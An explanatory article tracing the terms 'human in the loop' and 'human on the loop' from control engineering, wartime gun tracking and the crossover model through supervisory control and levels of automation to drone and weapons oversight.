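# Human in the loop and human on the loop: where the terms came from and what they came to mean

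## What is the loop, and what does it mean to be in it, on it or out of it?

"Human in the loop" and "human on the loop" describe the part a person plays in running an automated system. Control engineers, who design machinery that regulates itself, used "human in the loop" for a person who works as one component of such machinery. "Human on the loop" came later, for a person who watches a system run by itself and can step in. "Human out of the loop" covers systems that leave people no way to step in. Governments, companies and researchers now use these phrases well outside engineering, in discussing weapons, decisions about individuals, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. They often use them to assure the public that people remain in control.

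The "loop" is short for "control loop" or "feedback loop". The term probably comes from control theory, the mathematics of self-regulating systems, as Merat, Seppelt and colleagues suggest in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (2018).

### The feedback loop

A feedback loop is a circuit that measures a system's output, compares the measurement with a goal and uses the difference to correct the next action. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, explains it with a household furnace and a thermostat. A sensor in the thermostat measures the room's temperature, and the thermostat compares that reading with the setpoint, the temperature the householder has chosen. A controller turns the difference into a command to open or shut the gas valve, and the furnace, which is the actuator, changes the temperature of the house. The sensor measures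 the change and the circuit begins again.

In the textbook's example, it is 50°F outside and the thermostat is set to 55°F until 6 a.m., then to 65°F. The furnace lights and burns until the room is slightly warmer than 65°F, then shuts off. The house slowly loses heat, and when the room temperature drops a little below the setting, the furnace lights again. Nobody has to predict how cold the night will be or how much heat the walls will lose.

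But a loop corrects only what it measures. If the thermostat hangs near a lit fireplace, the furnace stays off and a person working in the study gets cold. Pearson also passes on a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees. His supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap, which lowered the reading while the nitroglycerin overheated.

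A closed-loop system uses feedback, while an open-loop system acts without measuring the result. *Introduction to Control Systems*, another textbook chapter, gives the electric toaster as its example of an open loop. Its example of a closed loop is a person steering a car by watching its position on the road, "assuming his or her eyes are open". With eyes shut, the driver could still turn the wheel but would have no feedback, so the loop would be open.

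Pearson puts figures on the difference with a simplified cruise control. In this car one extra degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and each 1% of uphill grade takes away 5 mph. If *u* is the throttle angle in degrees and *w* the grade in per cent, the speed *y* is

*y* = 10*u* − 5*w*.

An open-loop controller aiming at 65 mph sets the throttle at 6.5 degrees and leaves it there. On a level road the car does 65 mph. On a 1% grade it does 60, and the throttle stays where it was, because the controller takes no account of the speedometer. A closed-loop controller does read the speedometer, and it sets the throttle at ten times the gap between the desired speed *r* and the actual speed:

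*u* = 10(*r* − *y*).

Substituting this into the first equation gives

*y* = (100*r* − 5*w*) / 101.

The same hill now slows the car by about 0.05 mph, roughly a hundredth of the earlier loss. Feedback also has drawbacks. On the flat this car settles at about 64.4 mph, because the throttle opens only while the car is below its set speed. A stronger correction would narrow the gap, but a loop that corrects too strongly can become unstable, as when a public-address system squeals.

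A person can do the work of several of these parts. Toronto Metropolitan University's course notes *Types of Control Actions* list "Human-in-the-Loop" as one kind of closed-loop control, and their examples include driving a car and adjusting the water in a shower. They list the thermostat separately, under automatic feedback. Some machines combine the two. On a two-wheeled Segway, an automatic loop keeps the vehicle upright while the rider chooses direction and speed.

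Anti-aircraft gunnery was an early and very pure case. *A Study of Antiaircraft Tracking* (Atanasoff, Gaskill and colleagues, 1945) describes an observer who looks at an aircraft through a telescope and works a manual control to keep the crosshair on it. The observer's eye is the sensor, and the comparison is between the crosshair and the aircraft. The brain and nerves act as the controller, and the hand moves the telescope through the control. Each time the crosshair moves, the eye finds a new gap, and the cycle repeats for as long as the aircraft is in view. Bekey (1969), in *The Human Operator in Control Systems*, a report for NASA, points out that a furnace has a fixed setpoint, while the gunner's goal is an evasive target that keeps moving.

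A typical installation used three such people, two for the target's direction and one for its range. Atanasoff and colleagues compared their role to that of a servo-mechanism, a device that moves to follow a command, and engineers later described such operators with equations. If an operator looked away, the sight stopped following the target. In this original sense, a human in the loop is a part that the loop needs in order to work.

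### One person in three positions

Most of the systems that people now describe with these phrases produce decisions rather than control a crosshair or a furnace. For example, an agency that pays claims might use software to pick the ones to refuse. The software drafts 400 refusal letters a day, and each draft appears on one caseworker's screen.

Suppose first that no letter is sent until she approves it. If she is ill for a day, no refusals go out and 400 drafts wait for her return. She is *in the loop*, which, as a working definition, means that the system produces no decision or effect unless she acts.

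Now suppose the agency changes one rule, so that every letter goes out at five o'clock unless she has stopped it. If she is ill, all 400 claimants receive a refusal. She is now *on the loop*. She watches a system that acts by default, and she can stop or change what it does.

Finally, suppose that the software sends each letter as soon as it drafts it, and nobody can hold one back. The drafts may still appear on her screen, but the same 400 letters go out whether or not she is watching. The human is *out of the loop*, because no person can affect the decision while the system runs.

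The three arrangements differ in what happens when the caseworker does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) likens the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. On an ordinary day, the caseworker could read the same drafts and object to the same few under either rule, and the claimants would get the same letters. The difference shows when she is away or has fallen behind. At 400 drafts in a seven-hour day, she has about a minute for each. If she falls behind, claimants face delays when she must approve every letter, but some letters go out unread when they are sent unless she stops them.

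Her position can also differ from one decision to the next. The software in this example drafts only refusals, and the claims it passes for payment never reach her. Under the approval rule, she is therefore in the loop for refusals and out of it for payments. If the agency announced "a human in the loop" without saying for which decisions, the statement would be true only of refusals.

These are working definitions, and usage varies a good deal. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's AI institute HAI, applies the term to AI systems that include human feedback or intervention as part of their operation, whether people give guidance, correct errors or make final decisions. That would include the caseworker under both the approval rule and the veto rule. It would arguably also include a colleague who corrects a sample of the software's mistakes after the letters have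 gone out, so that later drafts improve. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop to the whole life of a system, from requirements and design to operation and governance. It is hard to think of a system that this definition would exclude. Even for the letters that nobody could stop, somebody was in the loop, because somebody specified the software.

Specialists also disagree about what the loop is. When Merat and colleagues, a working group of human-factors researchers from Europe, North America and Japan, tried to define "out of the loop" for drivers of automated cars, they found fundamental differences among themselves. One of the earliest uses they cite is in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, where Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace wrote, without defining the phrase, that the controller "could be left out of the loop" while the computer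 directed the planes. In later research on driving, some authors have used it to mean that the driver no longer physically controls the car, and others that she has stopped paying attention to the road and the system. A driver who steers while daydreaming is out of the loop only in the second sense.

The mental sense of "out of the loop" also matters outside cars. Suppose a caseworker can stop letters but has not looked at her screen since lunch. She is on the loop by the definition above, but a human-factors researcher could fairly describe her as out of it because she has lost track of what the system is doing.

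### Being informed and being in control

Ordinary speech also adds to the confusion, because being "in the loop" can mean either hearing about a decision or having a share in it. People who ask colleagues to "keep me in the loop" usually want news. *Meaning of 'In the loop'*, a page on UsingEnglish, a reference site for learners, defines the idiom only as being fully informed about an area or activity. *The American Heritage Idioms Dictionary* gives a wider sense in its entry for *in the loop*, in which the person receives information and also has a place in making the decision. It dates the expression to the 1970s and explains the loop as a circle of people among whom information or responsibility passes.

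People have long used the opposite phrase, *out of the loop*, to disclaim responsibility. Wiktionary's entry quotes a New York Times report of September 1976 in which a former Nixon aide, denying that he had solicited a campaign fund, explained, "I was out of the loop". The entry dates the idiom to around the 1970s and mentions a belief that it came from computing or telephony, so its connection with the engineers' loop is uncertain.

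*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two senses by the purpose of each loop. An information loop keeps people informed, and they are not normally expected to act. A control loop exists to produce action. Its sensors send measurements to the controller, which sends instructions to the actuators. Suppose the agency sends the caseworker a full report every evening on the letters that the software has already sent. She is in the loop in the office sense, but she has no control over the letters.

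Conversely, she could be in the control loop and know almost nothing about the claims she was refusing. Under the approval rule, no refusal could go out without her, but the agency might show her only a name, an amount and a button. A listener who hears "there is a human in the loop" may well picture someone who both understands the case and decides it, but the phrase can be true of someone who doesn't understand the case or, in its everyday sense, of someone who doesn't decide it.

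Wilson and colleagues also doubt that decision systems contain a loop at all. In the strict sense, a loop is a path that returns to where it began. They argue that this return path is missing when software helps to decide about people, because the information comes from many places and the outcome does not routinely go back to them. The objection fits the agency as described. After a refusal letter goes out, nobody measures whether the refusal was right, and the same software drafts the next day's letters. The arrangement is open-loop, closer to a toaster than to a thermostat. An appeals office could slowly close the loop if successful appeals led someone to correct the software. Until then, "the loop" is a figure of speech for a sequence of steps, one of which the caseworker performs. The working definitions still hold, since they depend on what happens when she does nothing and need no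 return path. But calling the sequence a loop does not mean that errors will be fed back and corrected, as they are with a thermostat.

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, found that nearly all practitioners agreed that human in the loop is the current default, and many expected human on the loop to follow. One interviewee, speaking about the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and then, as confidence in the system grew, to "incrementally release the human". In a defence-surveillance case, national law ruled out this move by requiring human responsibility for lethal decisions. At the agency, moving the caseworker from in the loop to on the loop would take one rule change. Letters that used to be held until the caseworker responded would be sent if the caseworker did nothing, and the agency could still tell claimants that a person oversees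 its refusals.

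## What did control engineers mean by a human in the loop?

An engineer designing a feedback loop has to know how each component responds to the one before it. Engineers working on powered gun mounts in the Second World War could measure the motor, the gears and the sight. But a person sat between the sight and the motor, and nobody had figures for how a person turns what he sees into a movement of the hand.

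### The missing figures

Control engineers represent a component by its transfer function, a mathematical description of how it turns its input into its output. If several components work one after another, engineers multiply their transfer functions to get the response of the whole chain, and can then work out whether the loop will settle on its goal or oscillate around it. This calculation requires every component's transfer function, so without one for the gunner, a designer had to build a mount and test it to learn whether it would track smoothly.

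Aircraft designers had worked in much the same way for decades. McRuer and Krendel (1974) wrote in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, a report for NATO's aerospace research group, that these cut-and-try methods "fostered many of the adventures and uncertainties of flight testing". Before the war, an author named Koppen had pointed out that a designer needed to know the pilot's characteristics as well as the airplane's. Earlier still, W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan had called a mathematical treatment of controlled flight almost impossible. They argued that a pilot might fly one machine according to certain laws but would change his methods, perhaps subconsciously, when he moved to another. McRuer and Krendel think the greater obstacle was that, until the early 1940s, engineers had no mature theory of feedback control into which they could fit a pilot.

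Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer in wartime England, pioneered the measurements. He tested the manual control of a power-driven gun, looking for a law relating the aiming error to the gunner's movement in response. He hoped the relationship would be roughly linear, so that twice the error would bring twice the movement. Engineers could then analyze the gunner with the theory they already applied to automatic servomechanisms. Tustin split the response into a linear part, the "describing function", and whatever did not fit, the "remnant".

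In the United States, A. Sobczyk and R. S. Phillips at the MIT Radiation Laboratory also assumed near-linearity in their gun-tracking studies, as did H. K. Weiss at the army's Aberdeen Proving Ground. After the war the US Navy and Air Force paid for similar research on pilots. Bekey lists spacecraft, submarines and cars among the later applications.

### "Only as a simple amplifier"

In *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems* (1954), Birmingham and Taylor of the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington concluded that engineers should design the mechanical parts of a system so that the person need act "only as a simple amplifier". They based this on evidence that simpler tasks make an operator's responses more precise and less variable, at least for short periods of activity.

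An amplifier multiplies its input by a fixed number. An operator acts as one by pushing the stick twice as hard when the display shows twice the error, and by ignoring everything else about the error, such as how long it has lasted or how fast it is growing. Few machines of the time could be controlled this simply, so Birmingham and Taylor described two ways of redesigning them.

They called one of these "unburdening", which meant relieving the operator of having to act as an integrator, a component that adds up its input over time. If a gunner is tracking an aircraft that crosses the sky at a steady rate, and the gun turns only as far as he turns his handwheel, he has to keep winding even while the crosshair is exactly on the target. His output has to keep growing although there is no error to drive it. If the handwheel instead sets the speed of a motor, he can find the right setting and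 hold the wheel still, and the motor does the integrating by continuing to turn the gun. A compromise between these designs, called aided tracking, lets one movement of the handwheel change both the gun's position and its speed.

"Quickening" meant giving the operator immediate knowledge of the effects of his own responses. It helps most with sluggish machines. For example, a spacecraft might turn faster and faster for as long as the pilot pushes the stick, gaining 1 degree per second every second. After half a second it has turned only an eighth of a degree, which the pilot can hardly see, but it is already turning at half a degree per second and will keep turning at that rate after the pilot lets go. A pilot who waits for a visible result will overshoot. If the display instead shows the angle plus twice the rate of turn, the marker moves 1.125 degrees in the same half-second, nine times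 as far as it would showing the angle alone, and the pilot can see the effect of the push immediately.

The equations show why this lets the pilot get by as a simple amplifier. Let *m* be the angle by which the craft is off its heading, *m′* its rate of turn and *m″* the rate at which that turn is changing. A pilot who pushes against the displayed error with a fixed gain *k* produces, with the plain display,

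*m″* = −*k m*.

This is the equation of a frictionless pendulum, and the craft swings back and forth across its heading for ever. With the quickened display the same pilot, doing the same simple thing, produces

*m″* = −*k*(*m* + 2*m′*).

The extra term works like friction, so the swings die away. With the plain display, the pilot had to judge the rate of turn and ease off early to stop them. A quickened display already accounts for the rate of turn, so the pilot doesn't have to judge it.

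Birmingham and Taylor knew that most people can learn to ease off early. *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort's 2022 study of where the "in the loop" terms came from, quotes their description of an operator who "modifies his transfer function and alters his gains" to suit the task. They called this adaptability a great boon to the designer, who could rely on the person to make the most of any control system, however inadequate. But it also meant that an equation fitted to a person in one loop was "quite invalid" for a different arrangement of person and machine. Crowley and Skan made the same objection. Birmingham and Taylor's answer was to keep the operator's task as simple as possible, so that he would have little need to adapt.

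If operators make up for a poor design, they have to work harder, and tests with skilled operators can make the design look better than it is.

### The crossover model

Researchers later found that the adaptation follows a pattern. In one set of trials that McRuer and Krendel describe, a professional instructor pilot watched a cathode-ray tube that displayed only the error, the gap between a randomly moving target and the output of a machine simulated on an analogue computer. The pilot tried to close the gap by pressing a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger. The machine responded to the stick differently in each trial. For the trial in which the machine's position simply followed the stick, the subject was a relatively untrained non-pilot. McRuer and Krendel compared the recorded traces by eye, shifting them until they overlapped as closely as possible, and read off the delay.

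| What the stick controlled | A comparable task | What the operator's output resembled | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's position | Holding a car's speed | The error added up over time | 0.18 s |
| The machine's speed | Steering a car's heading at low to moderate speed | The error itself | 0.14 s |
| The machine's acceleration | Turning a spacecraft that has no damping | The rate at which the error was changing | 0.43 s |
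| The speed of a machine that tends to run away | Steering an oversteering car above its critical speed | The error itself | 0.07 s |

In the unburdened arrangement, the stick controlled the machine's speed and the machine did the integrating. The pilot then behaved very much like Birmingham and Taylor's amplifier, apart from a delay of about a seventh of a second. When the stick controlled acceleration, without help from the display, the pilot had to respond to how fast the error was changing, and the delay was three times as long. These were illustrative trials with two subjects, but larger experiments also found longer delays when the operator had to anticipate.

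Operators did change their behaviour from one machine to the next, then, as Crowley and Skan had said they would. What stayed nearly constant was the product of operator and machine. In the engineers' notation, dividing by *s* stands for adding a signal up over time, multiplying by *s* stands for taking its rate of change, and e^(−τs) stands for a delay of τ seconds. When the stick controls speed, the machine contributes 1/*s* and the operator a constant. When it controls acceleration, the machine contributes 1/*s*² and the operator contributes *s*, which makes 1/*s* again. When it controls position, the machine contributes a constant and the operator supplies the 1/*s*. In each case the result is

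operator × machine = ω_c·e^(−τs) / *s*.

This is the crossover model. After a delay of τ seconds, the machine's output moves to reduce an error at a speed of ω_c times the error. If ω_c is 4 radians per second, an error of 1 degree makes the output move towards the target at 4 degrees per second after the delay. The output closely follows target movements well below ω_c, called the crossover frequency, and feedback has little effect on movements well above it.

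If an engineer changes the machine's sensitivity, the operator can adjust the strength of his own response so exactly that the crossover frequency stays the same. Birmingham and Taylor were right that no equation for the operator alone would carry over from one machine to another. The crossover model avoids this problem by describing the operator and the machine together.

With that equation an engineer can calculate when the loop will become unstable. A correction that arrives half a cycle late, or 180 degrees, pushes in the same direction as the error and makes it larger. The 1/*s* accounts for a lag of 90 degrees, and the delay adds more. What remains is the phase margin:

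phase margin = 90° − (180/π)·ω_c·τ.

At 4 radians per second, a full cycle takes about 1.57 seconds. A delay of 0.25 seconds reduces the phase margin by 57 degrees, to about 33 degrees, so the loop is stable, though it oscillates a little before settling. A delay of 0.4 seconds reduces the margin by nearly 92 degrees, which puts it below zero, and each swing is larger than the last. The longest delay the loop can have before it becomes unstable is a quarter of a cycle, or about 0.39 seconds.

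Measured delays fall on both sides of that limit. At this crossover frequency, the pilot's 0.14 seconds would leave a comfortable margin of 58 degrees, but the 0.43 seconds with the acceleration control would make the loop unstable. An operator with such a delay has to correct more gently to keep the loop stable. In the larger experiments, researchers used spectral analysis instead of matching traces by eye. Operators of a speed control had a delay of 0.18 seconds and a crossover frequency of 4.75 radians per second, which gives a margin of about 41 degrees. With an acceleration control, the delay was 0.33 seconds, the crossover frequency fell to 3.25 radians per second, and the margin fell to about 29 degrees.

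Slower correction means poorer tracking, and McRuer and Krendel give a rule of thumb for how much poorer. If the fastest movements of the target have a frequency of ω_i, and this is well below ω_c, then

mean squared error / mean squared target movement ≈ (1/3)·(ω_i/ω_c)².

For a target with movements of up to 1 radian per second, the typical error is about 12% of the typical target movement with the speed control and about 18% with the acceleration control. An engineer could compare two designs this way before anyone had built either.

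Researchers also used the model to measure how the operator's state affects performance. In the "critical task", the operator controls an unstable machine while the experimenter slowly makes it more unstable, until the operator loses control. The more unstable the machine, the less delay the loop can tolerate, so the point at which control is lost measures the operator's delay. Laboratories used the task to study the effects of alcohol, amphetamine, heat, noise, fatigue and enforced bed rest. Practice also measurably raises the crossover frequency and shortens the delay.

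The subjects in the main experiments behind the equation were highly motivated, well-trained men who gave the task their full attention, and the experimenters shielded them from disruptive conditions. McRuer and Krendel treat the results as the best performance that designers can expect from pilots. The model holds only around the crossover frequency, and it leaves out Tustin's remnant, the part of the operator's output that has no linear connection with the target's movement. If the target moves too fast to follow, operators track it less vigorously and the crossover frequency drops sharply. The formula also doesn't represent a person who looks away, misunderstands the goal or decides that the target is a friendly aircraft.

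McRuer and Krendel described the pilot as an "active, sophisticated, and knowledgeable system component" who judges how well the system is performing and acts on that judgement. They also warned that adapting to an awkward machine takes concentration and leaves the pilot less able to cope with the unexpected. Birmingham and Taylor would probably have agreed with this warning, since a machine that needs the pilot to act only as an amplifier leaves the pilot more attention for everything else.

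### When the phrase reached print

Engineers treated people as components of control loops for years before the first known printed use of "human in the loop". Anderson and Fort found the first distinct published use in a 1958 progress report from the Naval Research Laboratory, in an item on target tracking by Birmingham and colleagues. Birmingham had also helped develop the simple-amplifier argument at the same laboratory.

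They also found similar phrases. In 1948 Brown wrote of "components in the loop" without mentioning people, and in 1957 Bennett described experiments on the "tie-in of the human operator to the control loop" of an airborne navigation computer. Anderson and Fort's table of meanings gives 1954 for the sense of a person as a component to simplify and replace, but that is the date of Birmingham and Taylor's argument, not evidence that the phrase was in use then.

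"Out of the loop" appeared in print in 1963, only five years after the 1958 report. Joseph Shea, a manager of the Apollo programme, mentioned "man out of the loop" that year as one of many catch phrases already in use. Merat and colleagues cite an aircraft-control patent among the first uses, but it came nine years later. Shea treated the phrase as a question of which tasks a man does best and which an automatic system does best, and he suggested that the argument often came down to semantics.

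"Human in the loop" had entered print by 1958, but it may have appeared earlier. Anderson and Fort searched by hand, mainly in the Internet Archive and then in Google Scholar, for several combinations of words, including "in the loop" and "the loop". Such a search misses reports that nobody has scanned, and much of this work was military. Shea wrote "man", and the title of another Naval Research Laboratory report, Birmingham and Taylor's *Human engineering approach to design of man-operated continuous control systems*, has "man-operated", so an earlier "man in the loop" would not be surprising.

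Anderson and Fort also infer from Shea's remark and Brown's "components in the loop" that engineers were already using the phrase, or something close to it, in conversation in the 1940s. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for the printed date. An expression that was a catch phrase by 1963 must have been in use for some time, but not necessarily for fifteen years or more. Brown's words show that engineers spoke of things as being in a loop by 1948, but not whether they spoke of people that way.

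### Replacing the component

If a person is one component among others, an engineer can ask whether a different component would do the job better. According to Anderson and Fort, Birmingham thought mechanical parts should replace people wherever feasible. By 1966 an author named Alper was writing that a man could be "mechanized out of the loop".

Bekey's report, from the end of the 1960s, includes a table that compares men and machines as system components, adapted from a 1961 handbook chapter by J. Lyman and L. J. Fogel. According to the table, a man is light and relatively inexpensive and runs on less than 100 watts. He needs training, responds slowly, gets bored and is concerned for his own survival. But he can make sense of new situations and reach the same goal by another route when the usual one fails. Machines of the period had almost no ability to do either.

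Bekey acknowledged that, except in certain simple cases, nobody could yet clearly quantify how useful a man was compared with an automatic device. The crossover model could predict how well a trained pilot would track a moving target, but not the value of having someone aboard when a display failed or the target did something the designer had not anticipated. Engineers who kept a person in the loop for such reasons were relying on judgement.

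Safety was one of those reasons, and Birmingham and Taylor dealt with it separately. They accepted that some systems would need a person to monitor the machine. Since that person would be present anyway, he should also take over the work of any mechanical part he could outperform. Bennett in 1957, and Stotz, writing about computer systems in 1963, also had people monitoring a machine, so the idea of a human monitor is about as old as the phrase. But Anderson and Fort find that for Birmingham and Taylor the roles of monitor and component were completely separable, and that "in the loop" referred to the component.

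The gunner with his hand on the gun's control was in the loop. An officer standing behind him, ready to order a ceasefire, may have had far more say over what happened to the aircraft, but the engineers' equations did not include him. Work like the officer's became the operator's main job only with supervisory control, in which a computer closes the feedback loop while a person sets the goals and monitors the system.

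## Where did "human on the loop" come from?

A householder with a thermostat sets a temperature, leaves the furnace to reach it, and returns to the dial only if the house feels too hot or too cold. From the late 1960s, computers brought this division of labour to many jobs in which people had worked the controls themselves. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the new jobs as having "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The operator was still responsible for the whole system, but a computer now closed the feedback loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a description of the history of automatic control as a gradual taking-over of human functions; the wartime gunner's function was an obvious candidate.

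### Supervisory control

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, studied what this left for the person to do, under the name "supervisory control". *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles with mechanical arms and sensors. No robot could then do such jobs alone, so the practical course was to add some computing to a machine that a person already controlled remotely.

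Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes a system of this kind called SUPERMAN. The operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task, and the machine carried out the well-defined subtasks under supervision. On a sunken pipeline, for example, an operator might find the right valve and place the mechanical hand on it, then let the computer turn it.

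*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, lists five roles that Sheridan later set out for a supervisor. The supervisor plans the task, instructs the computer, monitors its work, intervenes when necessary and learns from the outcome. "On the loop" now suggests only monitoring and intervening. But the supervisor plans and instructs before the machine starts, and how well they do this affects how much monitoring and correction the machine will need.

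### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank also ranked, on a ten-level scale, the ways a person and a computer can share a decision. Later researchers reworded the scale. The table follows Chen and colleagues' version, which they adapted from a 2000 paper by Parasuraman and colleagues. The right-hand column adds what happens if the person does nothing.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
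|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The computer acts when the time runs out |
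| 7 | Acts, then informs the person as necessary | The computer acts |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it "decides" to | The computer acts |
| 10 | Makes all the decisions and ignores the person | The computer acts |

Engineers also call level 5 "management by consent" and level 6 "management by exception". Suppose a drone's software detects a storm ahead and works out a detour. At level 5 the drone stays on course for the storm until its operator approves the detour. At level 6 it takes the detour after, say, 30 seconds unless she forbids it. If she is too busy with another aircraft to respond, the drone flies into the storm at level 5 and around it at level 6.

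If the software had proposed firing at a truck and the operator had not responded, it would have held fire at level 5 and destroyed the truck at level 6. Which level is safer depends on whether it is worse to act wrongly or to wait too long. The caseworker with her refusal letters was at level 5 under the approval rule and at level 6 under the veto rule. Some later definitions of "in" and "on" the loop are based on this difference between approval and veto.

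From level 7 upwards, the computer acts without giving the person a chance to stop it, and the levels differ only in what the person is told. But the scale rates one decision at a time, and someone who couldn't stop one decision may still be able to change the next. A pilot who learns that her drone has turned left can order it to turn back, though she can't recall a bomb it has dropped.

### Loops inside loops

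Engineers draw the simultaneous decisions in a drone's flight as nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft stable. If a gust drops one wing, sensors measure the tilt and the autopilot moves the control surfaces to level the wings. The navigation loop around it compares the aircraft's position with its route. The outermost loop compares what the flight has achieved with what the mission requires.

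Each loop sets the goal for the loop inside it. The mission loop sets a destination, the navigation loop turns it into a heading and a height, and the flight loop turns those into movements of the control surfaces. The flight loop may make corrections many times a second, while the route might need changing every few minutes and the mission might not need changing at all.

The same operator can be out of one loop, on another and in a third. Suppose she has to photograph a bridge. The autopilot corrects for gusts and she can't interfere, so she is out of the flight loop. Software chooses the turns, but she can override it, so she is on the navigation loop. The camera takes no pictures until she selects a target, so she is in the mission loop.

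The outer loops depend on the inner ones, because an aircraft that has stalled cannot follow a route. An operator who must fly by hand has to attend to that first and has little attention left for the mission. This gives engineers a reason to automate the innermost loop first and work outwards.

Factories have a similar arrangement. Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues, in *The Human in the Loop in Automated Production Processes*, cite an account by Moray and Hancock that puts the physical plant in the inner loop, the operators in an intermediate one and management in the outer one, so even a manager who never touches a machine is in a loop.

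Which phrase applies can therefore depend on what the loop includes. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) makes this point about a weapon that a pilot releases at a target. If the loop includes the pilot's decision to release it, there is a human in the loop. The article calls the phrases "deeply ambiguous" unless the speaker specifies the loop.

The operator in J-UCAS, an American programme for unmanned combat aircraft, is an early example of a person on one loop and in another. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2004) reported that in February 2004 the programme's developers tested a control system aboard the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, using a crewed King Air in place of the drone. In normal operation the drone was to respond directly to the carrier's air traffic controllers. SpaceDaily explained that the operator would monitor that exchange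 without normally taking part in "the air traffic control loop". The operator could also change the drone's mission plan in flight, and the test simulated such changes in response to system failures and enemy activity. The report described the operator's role without using the term "on the loop".

### The first known uses

Other writers had described the role without using the phrase. *Human Systems and Enabling Technologies*, a chapter of a US Air Force study from the 1990s, has a category of "supervised" control, in which computers direct a system's functions and people supervise. Tony Wilson, an analyst at British Aerospace, sorted drones into four classes. For "remotely monitored" vehicles, he summed up the operator's job as "read a newspaper and intervene/override in an emergency". FlightGlobal reported his classes in an undated article, probably from before British Aerospace became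 part of BAE Systems in 1999.

In 2006 some specialists still used the older phrase, "in the loop", for supervisors. In *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, written for a NATO group on unmanned vehicles, Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006) wrote that operators would "always be in the loop in some fashion". They were discussing vehicles that would largely guide themselves.

The earliest published "human on the loop" that Anderson and Fort found is in a 2000 paper by McLaughlin and colleagues on haptic devices, which let a user feel virtual objects, in this case the exhibits of a virtual museum. A person holding such a device becomes part of its control loop and can make it unstable. In this system, an algorithm supervised the human, rather than the reverse, and compensated for the human's unpredictability. Anderson and Fort think "on" came from the user's "hands-on" contact with the object's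 surface. That is a guess about one paper, and they show no link between it and the later military uses. Someone who already knew "in the loop" could easily have arrived at "on" separately, as a word for a person standing further back.

Their next two examples both concern drones but use the phrase for rather different jobs. In 2011 Stouch and colleagues used it for a person who monitors the progress of software that plans drone missions. A year later Cummings and colleagues used it for people who actively guide such software as it plans how vehicles will search for, track and destroy targets.

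The US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), a plan for drones dated 18 May 2009, had already used the phrase to mean monitoring. The service's top civilian and top general approved the plan on 23 June, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009). The plan assumes that command systems will make possible "supervisory control ('man on the loop')", which equates the new phrase with Sheridan's term. A later and better-known passage reads, "Increasingly humans will no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'". They would monitor the execution of certain decisions and keep the power to override the system or change its level of autonomy during a mission.

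The loop in this passage is the OODA loop, not the gunner's feedback loop. The OODA loop is a military name for the cycle in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts, and it can contain an entire decision about whom to attack. The Flight Plan also predicted that machines would complete the cycle so quickly that it would become more like a straight line from perceiving to acting.

The phrase can't be traced to a single origin. The Flight Plan came two years before Anderson and Fort's first example of monitoring, but it may not be the first use. The plan puts "man on the loop" in brackets after "supervisory control", apparently to explain the technical term. This suggests that some readers already knew the phrase, though a writer introducing a new expression might do the same. As with "in the loop", the phrase may have circulated in briefings or unpublished documents for years.

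The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) argues that "in the loop" was originally an engineering requirement for a human who could halt the system, and that policymakers co-opted "on the loop" to distance people further from the system. The first claim doesn't fit the early engineering, which kept the monitor's role separate from that of the human in the loop. The second is more plausible, because the Flight Plan was an institution's programme for moving people back from the controls. But J-UCAS engineers had already designed such a role in 2004, and the Flight Plan's writers had practical reasons for wanting to expand it.

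By 2017, the monitoring sense was established in robotics. *Trusted Autonomy* (2017) reported that "on the loop" was increasingly replacing "in the loop" in that field, and defined it by the supervisor's ability to veto or stop what a robot had begun.

### Delay, numbers and speed

Radio delay can make it impractical to fly a distant aircraft by hand. The crossover model shows why. Geostationary satellites orbit about 36,000 km up, so a command sent through one takes at least 0.24 seconds to reach a drone, and the picture showing its effect takes another 0.24 seconds to come back. A trained operator's own delay with a speed control was 0.18 seconds in the laboratory, which makes 0.66 seconds in all. At the crossover frequency those operators reached, 4.75 radians per second,

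phase margin = 90° − (180/π) × 4.75 × 0.66 ≈ −90°.

The margin is far below zero, so the loop would be unstable. To recover the laboratory margin of 41 degrees, the operator would have to lower the crossover frequency to about 1.3 radians per second, just over a quarter of its previous value. An onboard autopilot avoids the radio delay.

Draper and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the inner loops. They add that a link with too little bandwidth gives the operator a "keyhole perspective", and that if the link fails, she can neither notice an unexpected event nor react to it. The drone then has to continue by itself under the rules it already has. In their example, it may use force only if a human operator has authorized it. A drone under that rule could fly home without a link, but it could not open fire on its own initiative.

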